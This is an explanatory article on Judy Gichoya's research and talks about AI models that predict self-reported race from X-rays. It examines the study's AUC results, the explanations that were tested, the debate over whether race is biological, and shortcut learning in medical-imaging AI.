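# Judy Gichoya's interviews and talks on hidden bias in medical AI

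## What did Gichoya's team discover, and what had she expected to find?

Judy Wawira Gichoya is an AI researcher and interventional radiologist (a doctor who treats patients using needles and catheters guided by medical images) at Emory University in Atlanta. In July 2021 she and her colleagues posted a study showing that ordinary image-reading AI can predict a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray alone, which radiologists do not believe they can do. She has since explained that result in podcasts, talks and press interviews, and much of what she says about bias in medical AI starts from it.

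Gichoya went to medical school at Moi University in Kenya during the HIV epidemic, when clinics had no organized way of knowing "who was dying, who was getting antiretrovirals", as she told Brown (2025) in *Beyond the Algorithm*. As a student, she worked on an open-source patient record system developed there to fix this. She credits that project for her habit of building large volunteer teams and releasing code for others to check. She trained in radiology and informatics in Indiana and did a fellowship in Oregon before moving to Emory, where she co-directs the HITI Lab. In Endovascular Today's *An Interview With Judy Wawira Gichoya, MD, MS, FSIIM* (2024), she says the lab builds datasets, examines AI for bias, tests it in real hospitals and trains data scientists.

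### How a classifier learns, and what AUC measures

In *AI in healthcare and the future of medicine*, a Cook Medical podcast from about December 2025, Gichoya briefly explains how to build an image classifier. For a stroke detector, you collect CT scans from patients with and without a stroke, and the network learns the patterns that separate the two groups.

The network passes the pixels through layers of adjustable numbers, called weights, and produces a score between 0 and 1. The training program compares the score with the correct label and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over thousands of images, then tests the finished network on patients left out of the training. Nobody specifies which features the network should use. The procedure is the same for any label, so the same code trains a race classifier if "stroke" is replaced with "Black". *Reading Race*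 (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of Gichoya's study, lists its authors alphabetically. It reports that the team used standard networks from a public software package, already trained on everyday photographs, and shrank most of the images to between 224 and 320 pixels a side.

The study measures success by AUC, the area under the curve. Suppose a model gives three stroke patients scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and gives three patients without a stroke scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each stroke patient with each patient without a stroke makes nine pairs. The stroke patient has the higher score in eight of them, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

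This measure differs from accuracy, which depends on where you put the cutoff. If you count every score above 0.55 as a stroke, the model is right about five of the six patients, but with a cutoff of 0.8 the same model is right about four. Accuracy also makes a model look better than it is when one group is small.

### What she said before July 2021

Gichoya was already a critic of medical AI, but at first she focused on a different fault. In *Phronesis of AI in radiology* (phronesis is Aristotle's word for practical wisdom), Gichoya, Nuthakki and colleagues (2018) attacked claims of "superhuman" performance. She made the same argument on a machine-learning podcast, in TWIML's *Phronesis of AI in Radiology with Judy Gichoya* (2019). A main target was CheXNet, a Stanford network whose developers reported that it matched radiologists at detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays.

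The 2018 paper criticizes CheXNet's labels because software extracted them from radiology reports, which radiologists write to answer a colleague's question. A radiologist may call an intensive-care X-ray "stable" because the tubes need no adjusting, whatever else the film shows. The comparison between CheXNet and radiologists also left out the clinical history, though a fever points toward pneumonia and recent anesthesia toward a partly collapsed lung. It scored the radiologists' answers as yes or no but gave the model credit for graded probabilities. The biases listed in the paper's table are radiologists' own errors in thinking, such as anchoring on a first impression.

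In December 2020 Gichoya moderated a session on AI and health equity at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). She told the audience that medical data come from a system with social and institutional biases, and that an algorithm trained on them without regard to those inequalities will end up "intuiting, if not magnifying, existing disparities." Her panelists were fairly hopeful, judging by *Can AI resolve bias in healthcare?* (Chamoff, 2020). Connie Lehman of Massachusetts General Hospital presented "race blind" models that estimate breast cancer risk from mammograms, with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.73 across racial groups. An older risk formula scored 0.64 for white women, 0.58 for African American women and 0.53 for Asian women. Seven months later, findings from Gichoya's team cast doubt on whether any model that uses mammograms should be called "race blind."

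Gichoya's remedy at this stage was better data. A February 2021 podcast, summarized in Podknife's *Judy Gichoya* (2021), covers the importance of diversifying the datasets used for AI and her work on federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without pooling their patients' records.

### A suggestion from Taiwan

Gichoya told the Association of Health Care Journalists that she had seen a call for papers on health disparities. Her team hoped the project that became the Reading Race study would show that "if you have more diversity in the dataset, you'll mitigate these biases." In the Cook Medical podcast, she describes herself at the start as an "ignorant academician". When Po-Chih Kuo, a collaborator in Taiwan, suggested at an early meeting that the models were encoding race, she replied, "No, you made a mistake."

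The story is slightly different in the synopsis of BackTable's *Race and AI in Radiology* (2022). There the team first builds a model to diagnose chest X-rays, sees that it works poorly for Black patients, and finds the race signal while looking for the reason. The two accounts fit together well enough, since Kuo's remark, as Gichoya quotes it, begins "It's because", so presumably the team already had a gap to explain.

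None of the published study's experiments tests the original idea by adding more diverse data and checking whether a gap in diagnosis closes. The evidence against that idea comes from earlier work that Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022) cite in the journal version. Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari, who also worked on the race study, had found with other colleagues that chest X-ray models wrongly marked Black and female patients as healthy more often than white and male patients, and under-representation in the training data did not fully account for such gaps.

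Emory's chest X-ray collection has slightly more Black patients than white ones, and the model trained on it recognized Black patients with an AUC of 0.99, the highest of the three chest X-ray models. So balancing a dataset does not remove race from the images. This result doesn't settle whether balancing reduces the errors, but the co-author Leo Anthony Celi seems about right when he says in MIT EECS's *Artificial intelligence predicts patients’ race from their medical images* that more representative data "is not a panacea".

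### The Reading Race study

The team used nine datasets. Three are large chest X-ray collections: MIMIC-CXR from Boston (53,073 patients), CheXpert from Stanford (65,400) and one from Emory (90,518). The others contain chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the neck and hand. Some of these are small, such as the 512-patient set used to train the CT model and the hand atlas, which has 691 patients.

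The labels are self-reported race, which Gichoya and colleagues define as "a social, political, and legal construct" and distinguish from genetic ancestry. The chest X-ray models classified patients as Asian, Black or white, and each AUC measures how well a model distinguished one group from the other two. There were too few Asian patients for every other type of image, so those models only distinguished Black patients from white patients. The team excluded Hispanic patients because hospitals recorded that category inconsistently, and Native American patients because there were too few.

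The team also externally validated each chest X-ray and CT model, testing it on data from hospitals that had supplied none of its training data.

| Type of image | Training data | AUC, same dataset | AUC, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert or Emory | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT | National Lung Screening Trial | 0.96 | 0.87 (Emory), 0.90 (Stanford) |
| Neck X-ray | Emory | 0.91 | no test |
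| Hand X-ray | Digital Hand Atlas | 0.87 | no test |
| Mammogram | Emory | 0.81 | no test |

The chest X-ray result is very well supported. For Black patients, the AUC never fell below 0.95 at an outside hospital. The low end of the range comes from Asian patients at Emory, who make up under 4 percent of that collection. The other results are less well supported. The AUC for hand X-rays is 0.87 in one of the paper's tables and 0.91 in another, on a test set of about 140 people. For mammograms, the preprint gave 0.91 in one place and 0.84 in another, and the journal version gives 0.81.

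Press accounts reported the results as percentage accuracy, which is not the same as AUC. Emory University School of Medicine wrote "more than 90% accurate", and the Boston Globe, as quoted in Slashdot's *MIT, Harvard Scientists Find AI Can Recognize Race From X-rays*, wrote "90 percent accuracy". An AUC of 0.98 means that if you pick one Black patient and one other patient at random, the model gives the Black patient the higher "Black" score 98 times in 100. A model that never answered "Black" would have an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance, but would still be right about more than nine in ten of the CheXpert patients whose race is on record.

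The study gives less support to the claim that radiologists cannot identify race from medical images than to the claim that AI can. It did not test whether radiologists could guess race from the same images. Gichoya and colleagues call the idea that they cannot a "widely held, but tacit, belief" in the profession.

### The explanations the team tested

The obvious explanation is that the models were picking up something ordinary that differs between groups, such as weight or illness. The team could test this by trying to predict race from the suspected factor alone, or by removing the factor or holding it constant and seeing whether the image model could still predict race.

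Body mass index does not explain the image model's ability to predict race. Alone, it predicted race in CheXpert with an AUC of 0.55, while the image model still reached 0.92 to 0.99 within separate weight bands. For mammograms, the AUC was 0.54 using breast density alone, 0.61 using density and age, and 0.81 using the image. A statistical model combining age, sex, disease and body build reached at most 0.65.

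Disease can't be the main explanation, because the 14 diagnostic labels predicted race with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.61, while the image model scored 0.91 to 0.95 on X-rays with no abnormal finding. But when the team trained a model on a version of MIMIC-CXR with disease evenly distributed across groups, the AUC for Black patients was only 0.75. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, which may account for some of the drop. The paper's discussion section does not address the drop.

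Bone density was a plausible explanation, since earlier studies had found higher average bone mineral density in Black patients. The team capped the brightest pixels, which are mostly bone, at 60 percent intensity and retrained. The AUC for identifying Black patients was 0.96 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.95 on CheXpert. Gichoya and colleagues admit that they could not check how much bone remained visible. They also tested whether older patients were easier to classify, on the theory that the bodily effects of discrimination build up over a lifetime, and found no appreciable difference.

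Differences in scanners don't seem to explain the result. If Black patients tend to go to hospitals with older scanners, a model could predict race by recognizing the scanner. But models trained on images from a single machine type or a single hospital site did about as well, and the models' success at outside hospitals is further evidence against this explanation.

Degrading the images hurt the models' performance more than the publicity suggests. The AUC stayed above 0.95 at resolutions of 160 by 160 pixels or more. At 4 by 4 pixels, where nobody could recognize a chest, Banerjee and colleagues still got 0.63 to 0.66, slightly better than chance. Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. According to Emory's account, fuzzy images "did not significantly affect" the models, which is hard to reconcile with those numbers.

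Filtering produced the strangest result. An image can be split into low frequencies, which carry broad shapes, and high frequencies, which carry edges and fine texture. Performance held up with only the low frequencies until the picture was badly blurred. With only the high frequencies, it remained strong long after the radiologists on the team could no longer tell they were looking at an X-ray.

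To find where the signal was in each chest X-ray, the team divided the image into a three-by-three grid. Blanking out any one square barely changed the AUC for distinguishing white patients from everyone else, which stayed at 0.90 or 0.91. Training on a single square gave an AUC of 0.87 or 0.88 for the top row, about 0.81 for the middle row, and between 0.60 and 0.75 for the bottom row. Gichoya and colleagues write that one ninth of the image was in most cases almost as good as the whole, but this overstates the results for the lower two rows. Still, the signal isn't confined to one region, which rules out simple giveaways like a hospital's marker in the corner of the film.

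So the team could not identify the cause, though they acknowledge that several small factors together might explain part of it. They also report a conflicting result from Jabbour and colleagues, who got an AUC of only 0.66 for race using X-rays from 1,296 patients. Gichoya's team suspects the result was lower because of how that group reused a model trained on other hospitals' data, but had no access to the X-rays to check.

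### Predicting race and relying on it

Every figure so far comes from a model that the team trained to predict race. Hospitals instead use models trained to detect pneumonia or a collapsed lung, and the figures don't show whether those models rely on race.

In the preprint, Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease in MIMIC-CXR, replaced its last layer, and trained only the new layer to predict race from the features the network already extracted. The AUC was 0.80 for Asian, 0.86 for Black and 0.84 for white patients. The network's inner layers therefore contained a good deal of information about race. But the experiment did not test whether any diagnosis depended on that information, and a network can contain information that has little effect on its output. The team left the AUC figures out of the results in the journal version, and did not test a commercial product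 in either version.

Gichoya and colleagues concede that their work "did not establish new disparities in AI model performance by race." Three sentences later they write that AI models "appear to make use of this capability to produce different health outcomes", but none of their experiments supports that. Other researchers had found racial gaps in diagnosis, this team found that models can recognize race, and Gichoya and colleagues assume that this ability causes the gaps. That may be true, but testing it would require removing the race signal from a diagnostic model with a known gap and seeing whether the gap closes.

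## How has she explained race recognition to the public?

In her first comments to the press, Gichoya discussed the untested possibility that models that recognize race also rely on it. In Wired's *These Algorithms Look at X-Rays-and Somehow Detect Your Race* (2021), she said that a model able to "see" race in a scan is probably primed to learn inappropriate associations too. Hospital records reflect unequal treatment, so a model trained on them could guess a patient's race and favor the diagnosis that group usually received. Two patients with the same signs of disease would then get different diagnoses. At this stage she wanted to "educate people about this problem" and look for ways to reduce it.

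Her co-author Lauren Oakden-Rayner, who directed medical imaging research at a hospital in Adelaide, was blunter. She called the ability "the worst superpower" and said that commercial models "can almost certainly identify the race of patients", although the team had not tested any. Wired, unlike Emory and the Boston Globe, correctly described the scores as how often the algorithm could identify which of two images came from a Black patient.

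### A danger radiologists cannot see

By May 2022, when The Lancet Digital Health published the study, Gichoya had a fuller argument. She told Emory University School of Medicine that radiology is "race agnostic", meaning that a radiologist doesn't need to know a patient's race to find a tumor on a CT scan or a fracture on an X-ray. If a model uses race anyway and makes race-specific errors, she said, radiologists "will not be able to tell", because they can't see what the model is detecting.

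Gichoya overstated things when she told Emory that human experts can't identify race from images, "so we can't mitigate this problem." That is right about single patients but not about hospitals. Suppose a model misses collapsed lungs in Black patients twice as often as in white patients. A radiologist who looks at one of the films the model got wrong may well spot the collapsed lung, but nothing in the film shows that race had anything to do with the mistake. A hospital can find the pattern through subgroup analysis, which compares the model's miss rates across the racial groups in the hospital's own records, without knowing how the model recognizes race. Oakden-Rayner had already asked for such checks in Wired, and wanted companies to disclose the results.

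Emory also reports her "real fear" that all AI models used in medical imaging are at great risk of causing great harm. The study doesn't support such a broad claim because it did not show that any diagnostic model relied on race.

By then Gichoya had given dozens of interviews and hospital lectures, and according to Emory she made the same point in every talk: the ability to predict race is not itself the important issue. She worried that models can learn race "without us even knowing it." The distinction is sensible, because a patient's race is usually in the chart already and there is little to gain from predicting it from a medical image. But the message was hard to get across when the ability itself drew the most attention. Gichoya, Leo Anthony Celi and Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari appeared on The Lancet Digital Health's own podcast, and the blurb for their episode, *Reading race*, mentions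 only "how algorithms can predict a patient's race".

### Publishing before peer review

The team posted its preprint ten months before the journal version came out. Gichoya told Emory that "some of the editors," whom she didn't name, were asking "how dare we publish this paper without peer review." She argued that the findings were "so troublesome" that other researchers needed to be able to start work on them. The team also released its code to find out whether others "could see something we missed."

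In the Cook Medical podcast, she makes releasing the code sound more like a requirement, saying that to publish the paper, "we had to release the code" and make the experiments easy to repeat. She may only mean that nobody would have believed the result otherwise.

The early release of the preprint looks justified, though the editors had reasonable concerns. The preprint gave two different AUCs for mammograms, and the press was reporting its results long before the journal version gave a third. But two of the three large chest X-ray collections were open to outside researchers, so anyone with the code could rerun the central experiment, which peer reviewers seldom do. The chest X-ray result, which was the one people were arguing about, also changed little in review.

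According to an Emory article, some people misunderstood the methods, some did not believe the team had properly tested other explanations, and some were outraged that the paper was published. As the argument spread beyond scientists, others attacked the team for suggesting that racial bias was a problem. Gichoya remembers a debate on Reddit with some great comments and some "very toxic" ones. The attention also helped her. The trade site AuntMinnie named her the most influential radiology researcher of 2021, and she calls the study "the biggest paper of my career". A shorter version of the article on Emory University's main news page left out the dispute.

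Some of the doubts were well informed. Paul Taylor (2021), in the London Review of Books, called the preprint "exceptionally careful and thorough" but pointed out that results this good are often a sign of a flawed method. He suggested that the university hospitals might have an unusual mix of patients, or that the patients whose race was recorded might be unusual. The AUC of 0.63 on four-by-four-pixel images bothered him most. He wrote that it "stretches credulity" that an algorithm could get even a hint of a social category from so little data. But sixteen gray values still show how bright the picture is overall and roughly where the bright parts are, and other researchers later found that brightness carries information about race.

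### "Hidden signals" and Judy's X-ray

In October 2022 Gichoya used a new phrase, saying that the AI predicts race from "hidden signals" it picks up in the scans. Her explanation appeared in a press release from the National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering, a US government institute where she was a visiting data scholar. Medical Xpress ran the release as *Study finds that artificial intelligence can determine race from medical images* (2022).

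In the same release, she still warns that researchers need to understand the ability quickly so that later uses of AI do not harm minority patients. She had already expressed hope in May, when she told Emory that the ability might help reduce bias once researchers understood it: "We can harness it for good." By the BackTable episode, released five days before the press release, her interest had widened to what else a model might learn from a scan, such as a patient's exposure to pollution.

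Over the next two years, "hidden signals" came to cover much more than race. In August 2024 she told Endovascular Today that she now sums up the work in talks by showing a chest X-ray belonging to "Judy" and listing what it reveals. Judy is female and Black, and her chest looks older than she is. She has chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting lung disease that makes it hard to breathe out) and congestive heart failure, and her health care will cost about $15,000 over the next three years.

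The slide is memorable, but it lumps together very different things. Radiologists routinely see signs of heart failure and lung disease on chest X-rays, so those signals are not hidden. The cost is a forecast that depends on things outside Judy's body, such as where she gets treated, and Gichoya gives no margin of error for it in the interview. Race is a label that Judy chose for herself. Someone who hears "female, Black, heart failure" listed together could easily conclude that race is a fact about the chest like the others, which is what Gichoya most wants to prevent.

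### Does the finding prove that race is biological?

Gichoya told Endovascular Today that many people would respond to race recognition by saying, "You're then proving that there is a biological difference."

A physician argues for that view in Quillette's *More Than Just a Social Construct* (2023), disputing statements by the American Medical Association and other bodies that race is social and not biological. The physician cites mostly medical evidence. High blood pressure is more common in Black Americans and harder to control, and a combination of two heart failure drugs cut deaths among self-identified Black patients by 43 percent, without the same benefit in white patients. The physician also cites a 2005 study of 3,636 people in which genetic tests matched self-reported race or ethnicity in 99.86 percent of cases.

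The physician then cites the X-ray finding as the "newest evidence". Gichoya's team defined race as social, but its models could still identify it from images of the inside of the body. The physician argues that because an X-ray doesn't show how other people treat you, the race label must be associated with something physical.

The physician makes one important mistake in the essay, writing that the AI "had never been programmed to detect race". The team trained its models on race labels to do just that. The argument still holds, because the training would have failed if the labels had matched nothing in the images.

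Oakden-Rayner had already addressed the practical side of this complaint, the fear that doctors who ignore race will treat Black patients worse. Replying to a critic of her blog post about the study, she wrote, "We are not arguing for the removal of race from medical decision making". Emory quotes her as wanting any use of race to be explicit, so that doctors decide when to use it, rather than an algorithm trained on biased practice. A doctor who openly considers race when prescribing those heart failure drugs would meet that standard.

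Gichoya told Endovascular Today that race is "a social and legal construct" and that her finding does not imply biological differences. On the Cook Medical podcast, she said that race is "just how people see you", including how the legal system sees you and how you see yourself.

That definition can't settle the argument alone, because a social category can still correlate with physical differences. "Coal miner" is a job, but radiologists can sometimes recognize a miner from dust damage in the lungs. The same example also counts against the physician in Quillette, because the damage is physical but not inborn. A race label could correlate with something in an X-ray because of ancestry, how people have lived, or how the hospital took the picture.

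X-ray dosing provides a historical example of the last kind. *Equity, diversity, and inclusion* (2026), a review of inequality in radiology, reports that X-ray staff routinely gave Black patients higher radiation doses until 1968 because of an old, unfounded belief that they had denser bones and thicker skin. A higher dose changes the film's exposure, so a model trained on those films might have identified the Black patients even if their bodies were no different from anyone else's. The images in the Reading Race study are decades newer, so this practice can't explain its results, but it shows how a belief about race can affect an X-ray. Gichoya gave Endovascular Today a present-day example, saying that models can also predict race from doctors' notes, often because of words such as "difficult" or "aggressive", which come from the person writing the note.

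Even if some of the signal in X-rays turns out to be inherited anatomy, that wouldn't show that humanity divides naturally into the study's three groups, because the models could only choose among categories the team had set. The biologist Jerry Coyne, who rejects the view that race is purely social, writes in Why Evolution Is True's *JAMA and race* (2021) that human genetic clusters correspond to geography. But he adds that there are clusters within clusters, and that where you draw the line and call one a race "is purely subjective". The anthropologist Jada Benn Torres similarly says in Undark's *What's in a Genome?* that "the variation exists" and culture turns it into categories, so a person who counts as white in the United States today might not have in 1922. Gichoya asks what will happen to models that rely on race as more people identify as mixed.

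So the critics haven't shown that race is a biological category. But Gichoya goes beyond her evidence too when she says on the Cook Medical podcast that "this is not a biologic difference." Gichoya and colleagues used self-reported race in all of their experiments and never compared it with genetic ancestry. She also says she doesn't know what the models are using, so she can't rule out that they rely partly on average differences in anatomy. Paul Yi, a University of Maryland radiologist who was not involved in the study, put it better in Wired when he called race a social construct that "can be associated with differences in anatomy".

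### Is the mechanism still unknown?

Looking back for Cook Medical around December 2025, Gichoya said she had gone into the race recognition project out of curiosity and in a "very naive" way. She is an immigrant and has since learned a lot about American history and what African Americans face. She thinks it would have been "almost impossible to ask that question" if she had known this then. She also said that "nobody teaches you how to communicate your science", and that doing it well includes having the humility to say when you don't know.

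Gichoya still says that how AI recognizes race in medical images is unexplained: "We still cannot say what the one thing is". That is literally correct, but her 2024 statement, "we don't know why these signals exist", leaves out a fair amount that other researchers have learned. They can explain most of the effect in heart ultrasound, where it was weak to begin with. In chest X-rays, they have found several contributing causes, but how much of the effect these explain together remains uncertain.

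In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained models on ultrasound videos from Stanford and tested them at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. The AUC was 0.85 for sex but only 0.63 to 0.71 for race. They then deliberately skewed the data. In the extreme case, every white patient was a man and every other patient was a woman, and the AUC for race rose to about 0.85 because the model only had to recognize men. With the sexes balanced, the AUC was 0.57. A list of each patient's other illnesses, with no video, predicted race with an AUC of 0.62, about as well as a model trained on the Cedars-Sinai videos.

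This can't fully explain the results for chest X-rays, where age, sex, disease and body build together predicted race far less well than the images did. Duffy and colleagues say their result may not apply to other kinds of scan.

The most promising explanation for how AI recognizes race in chest X-rays is the way hospitals take them. William Lotter reported in Nature Communications in 2024 that acquisition settings influence how AI recognizes race. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) summarize his finding as showing that technical factors such as view position are "major contributors", though they don't say how much of the effect these factors explain. View position is the direction in which the X-ray beam passes through the body. The beam usually enters from behind when patients can stand, but often enters from the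 front when they are too ill to stand, which makes the heart look bigger. If one racial group in a dataset has more X-rays taken from the front than another, the view is a clue to race.

This weakens an argument that many people found persuasive in 2021. Yi told Wired that the models' success at other hospitals seemed to rule out differences in equipment or procedure as the explanation. External validation rules out the quirks of a single hospital, but not habits that hospitals share. If Black patients were more likely to get bedside X-rays in Boston, Atlanta and Stanford alike, a model that had learned to recognize bedside X-rays would pass the test at all three.

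Brightness also carries information about race. Sutariya and Petersen cite a 2023 study by Burns and colleagues that predicted race from the grayscale histogram, a count of how many pixels have each shade of gray. The histogram contains no shapes or positions, so this fits the earlier finding that the signal is spread across the whole image. The result doesn't show where the signal comes from, because the shades depend on the patient's body, the exposure and the software that processes the picture.

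Sutariya and Petersen also ran much the same test as the preprint's to see how much race information a disease-detecting network holds in its inner layers. They got an AUC of 0.64, while Banerjee and colleagues had got AUCs of at least 0.80. Sutariya and Petersen had dropped the side views because of Lotter's finding, but they also kept only one image per patient, varied the images during training and added Hispanic patients, so it's hard to know which change mattered. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered the AUC from 0.64 to 0.63, and from 0.62 to 0.57 on X-rays from another hospital.

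In *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025), models distinguished Black patients from white patients very accurately using heart MRI scans, even after the researchers removed the heart from the images. They were less accurate on images cropped tightly around the heart. The models responded most to the fat under the skin and to image artefacts, which are marks left by the scanning process. Because fat is part of the body but artefacts are not, the study doesn't clearly support either side of the argument about biology.

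In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues at Stanford (2026) make the boldest claim, that models separate racial groups by differences in how the images were acquired and "not by anatomy". They base this on an AI system they built to compare two large sets of chest X-rays and describe in words how they differ. The claim about acquisition fits Lotter's finding, but the claim that anatomy plays no part is much harder to accept. When the team tested the system on pairs of image sets with a known difference, its top answer was right 47 percent of the time, and 23 percent on the hard pairs. The system can also report only differences that it can put into words, such as a tube in the chest or a smaller lung. The Reading Race models could still recognize race in filtered images that radiologists no longer recognized as X-rays, and the system would probably miss whatever was left in those images.

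## How does she explain shortcut learning, and do the studies bear her out?

Gichoya treats race recognition as part of a wider problem called shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in its training data but isn't what the model is meant to detect. She gave a full account at the Gilbert W. Beebe Symposium, a National Academies meeting on AI and radiation in medicine. Her slides, *Shortcuts causing bias in medical imaging*, list disclosures updated in December 2024 and advertise an event in August 2025, so she probably spoke between those dates. The National Academies' *Bias, Ethics, and Regulatory Issues* (2025) summarizes the talk.

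Her example is a network that has to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows have grass in the background and most of camels have sand, so the network can get nearly every training image right by checking the background. It will then mistake a cow standing on sand for a camel. Training doesn't correct this because it only penalizes wrong answers, and the background almost always gives the right answer on these photographs.

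A 2023 review with Gichoya as corresponding author, *"Shortcuts" Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues), gives a medical version. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube in the chest, so many X-rays labeled "collapsed lung" show a tube. A model that has learned to rely on the tube misses patients who don't have one yet, who most need the diagnosis.

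Gichoya told the symposium that "these shortcuts are everywhere" and called them the biggest hurdle to regular use of AI in medical imaging. The studies she cites support the first claim better than the second, because they find shortcuts in many kinds of image but don't examine why hospitals adopt or reject AI. Etta Pisano of the American College of Radiology described a different obstacle in the same session. Software for reading mammograms did very well in tests with small groups of radiologists, and insurers paid for it, but a large registry study published 20 years after the software's adoption found no difference in patient outcomes.

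### Recognizing the hospital instead of the pneumonia

Gichoya's best evidence comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, then tested them on X-rays from those two sites and from Indiana. Pneumonia labels were attached to 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2 percent of the NIH images.

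A sample of 1,000 images from each hospital would include 342 pneumonia cases from Mount Sinai and 12 from the NIH. A model that ignored the lungs, recognized the hospital, and called every Mount Sinai image positive would catch 342 of the 354 cases and correctly label 988 of the 1,646 healthy patients as negative.

The AUC is the share of all pairs of one case and one healthy patient that the model ranks correctly, with ties counting as half. In 58 percent of the pairs, the case comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy patient from the NIH, so the model ranks them correctly. In about 41 percent, both come from the same hospital and tie. That gives an AUC of about 0.78, which looks respectable. But within either hospital every patient gets the same score, so the AUC there is 0.5.

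Zech and colleagues did this calculation on their real test images and got 0.861. The figure is higher than in the example because nearly three quarters of those images came from the NIH, where almost nobody had pneumonia.

The team trained a network to recognize which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9 percent of the images from both hospitals. It used the metal token that technicians place in a corner to mark left or right, but it could also identify the hospital from most regions of the image without the token. The pneumonia network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone.

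The team then built five sets of images that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. The overall pneumonia rate was 5 percent in every set.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
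| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital doesn't help predict the disease, the networks do equally well everywhere. As it becomes more predictive, their scores rise at familiar hospitals and fall in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the networks used the shortcut, because the results changed when the researchers changed how useful the shortcut was.

The symposium summary slightly overstates the results by reporting that the model trained at Mount Sinai did poorly at both other sites. The model's AUC fell from 0.80 at Mount Sinai to 0.72 at the NIH, but the drop to 0.76 in Indiana could be due to chance, since only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

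### Shortcuts that pass an outside test

Gichoya calls collections stitched together from mismatched sources "Frankenstein datasets". The developers of the early COVID-19 detectors used an extreme version. They took all the COVID images from one source and all the others from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a COVID-19 detector using 408 COVID images from journal figures and websites and 112,120 NIH X-rays. Its predictive performance fell by half on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Training on the Spanish images didn't solve the problem, even though those COVID and non-COVID images came from the same region. To confirm one of the shortcuts, the team swapped the left-right markers between a COVID image and a non-COVID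 image, and the model's predictions shifted with them.

According to the symposium summary, "the same" model could also predict a patient's sex almost perfectly, which it presents as shortcut learning. But DeGrave and colleagues were making a different point when they tested separately whether networks can detect sex and found that this ability carries over to new hospitals. If men are more likely than women to have COVID at most hospitals, a COVID detector could score better by recognizing men and still pass external validation, just as a race model that recognized bedside X-rays could.

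### Hips, knees and pathology slides

For hip fractures, Gichoya relies on Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*. Their model detected fractures at Mount Sinai with an AUC of 0.78. The team then compared the fracture cases with increasingly similar patients who had no fracture. Matching on age and sex barely changed the AUC (0.76), but adding body mass index, pain and recent falls lowered it to 0.67. It fell to 0.52, about the same as guessing, when the team also matched details such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. A model that used only those hospital details, with no X-rays, had an AUC of 0.89.

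According to the summary, Gichoya used this example to warn that an AUC of 0.99 should prompt a search for errors instead of a celebration. The example doesn't fit the warning very well, because the model that failed had scored only 0.78. Badgeley and colleagues also tested another team's hip fracture model, from Adelaide, which had scored 0.99. It still scored 0.99 after matching, though they had fewer details to match on. Its developers had cropped the images to the hip joint, kept much finer detail and trained on far more fractures. It's sensible to be suspicious of very high scores, but a hospital that checked only those would have missed the problem with the Mount Sinai model.

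The summary's account of the knee X-rays looks wrong. It says Gichoya and her students could tell which hospital an image came from by slight differences in the placement of a metal rod. Her slides instead cite a 2024 paper by Hill, Koback and Schilling of Dartmouth. Their models "predicted" from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026), a commentary on the language people use about AI, points out that the accuracy for beans was only moderate.

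The part about hospitals may come from a separate paper by the same group. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) identified which clinical center a knee X-ray came from with over 95 percent accuracy. They also found that patients differed considerably between centers, which presumably explains how a knee X-ray can contain information about eating beans. Removing the clues did little good. Hill told Dartmouth Health that when you block one, the model learns another that it had previously ignored.

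Gichoya also wanted to answer people who think shortcuts only affect badly made software. She cited Lenskjold, Brejnebøl and colleagues (2024), *Artificial intelligence tools trained on human-labeled data reflect human biases*. They tested a commercial product that grades knee arthritis and is cleared for sale in the United States and Europe. They flipped each image so that a left knee looked like a right one. The grade changed for 13.6 percent of a group of 8,273 patients and for 20 to 22 percent of a smaller set.

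The summary's conclusion that the product relies on the knee's position "rather than actual joint pathology" is much too strong. Most grades stayed the same, and Lenskjold and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the product and senior radiologists. A knee on the border between two grades might also change grade after any small alteration to the image. Still, flipping the image doesn't change how much arthritis the knee has, so the product is responding to something it should ignore. Gichoya suggests that the software learned that right knees usually show more wear. Lenskjold and colleagues suspect the training labels, because the people who made them may grade left and right knees differently.

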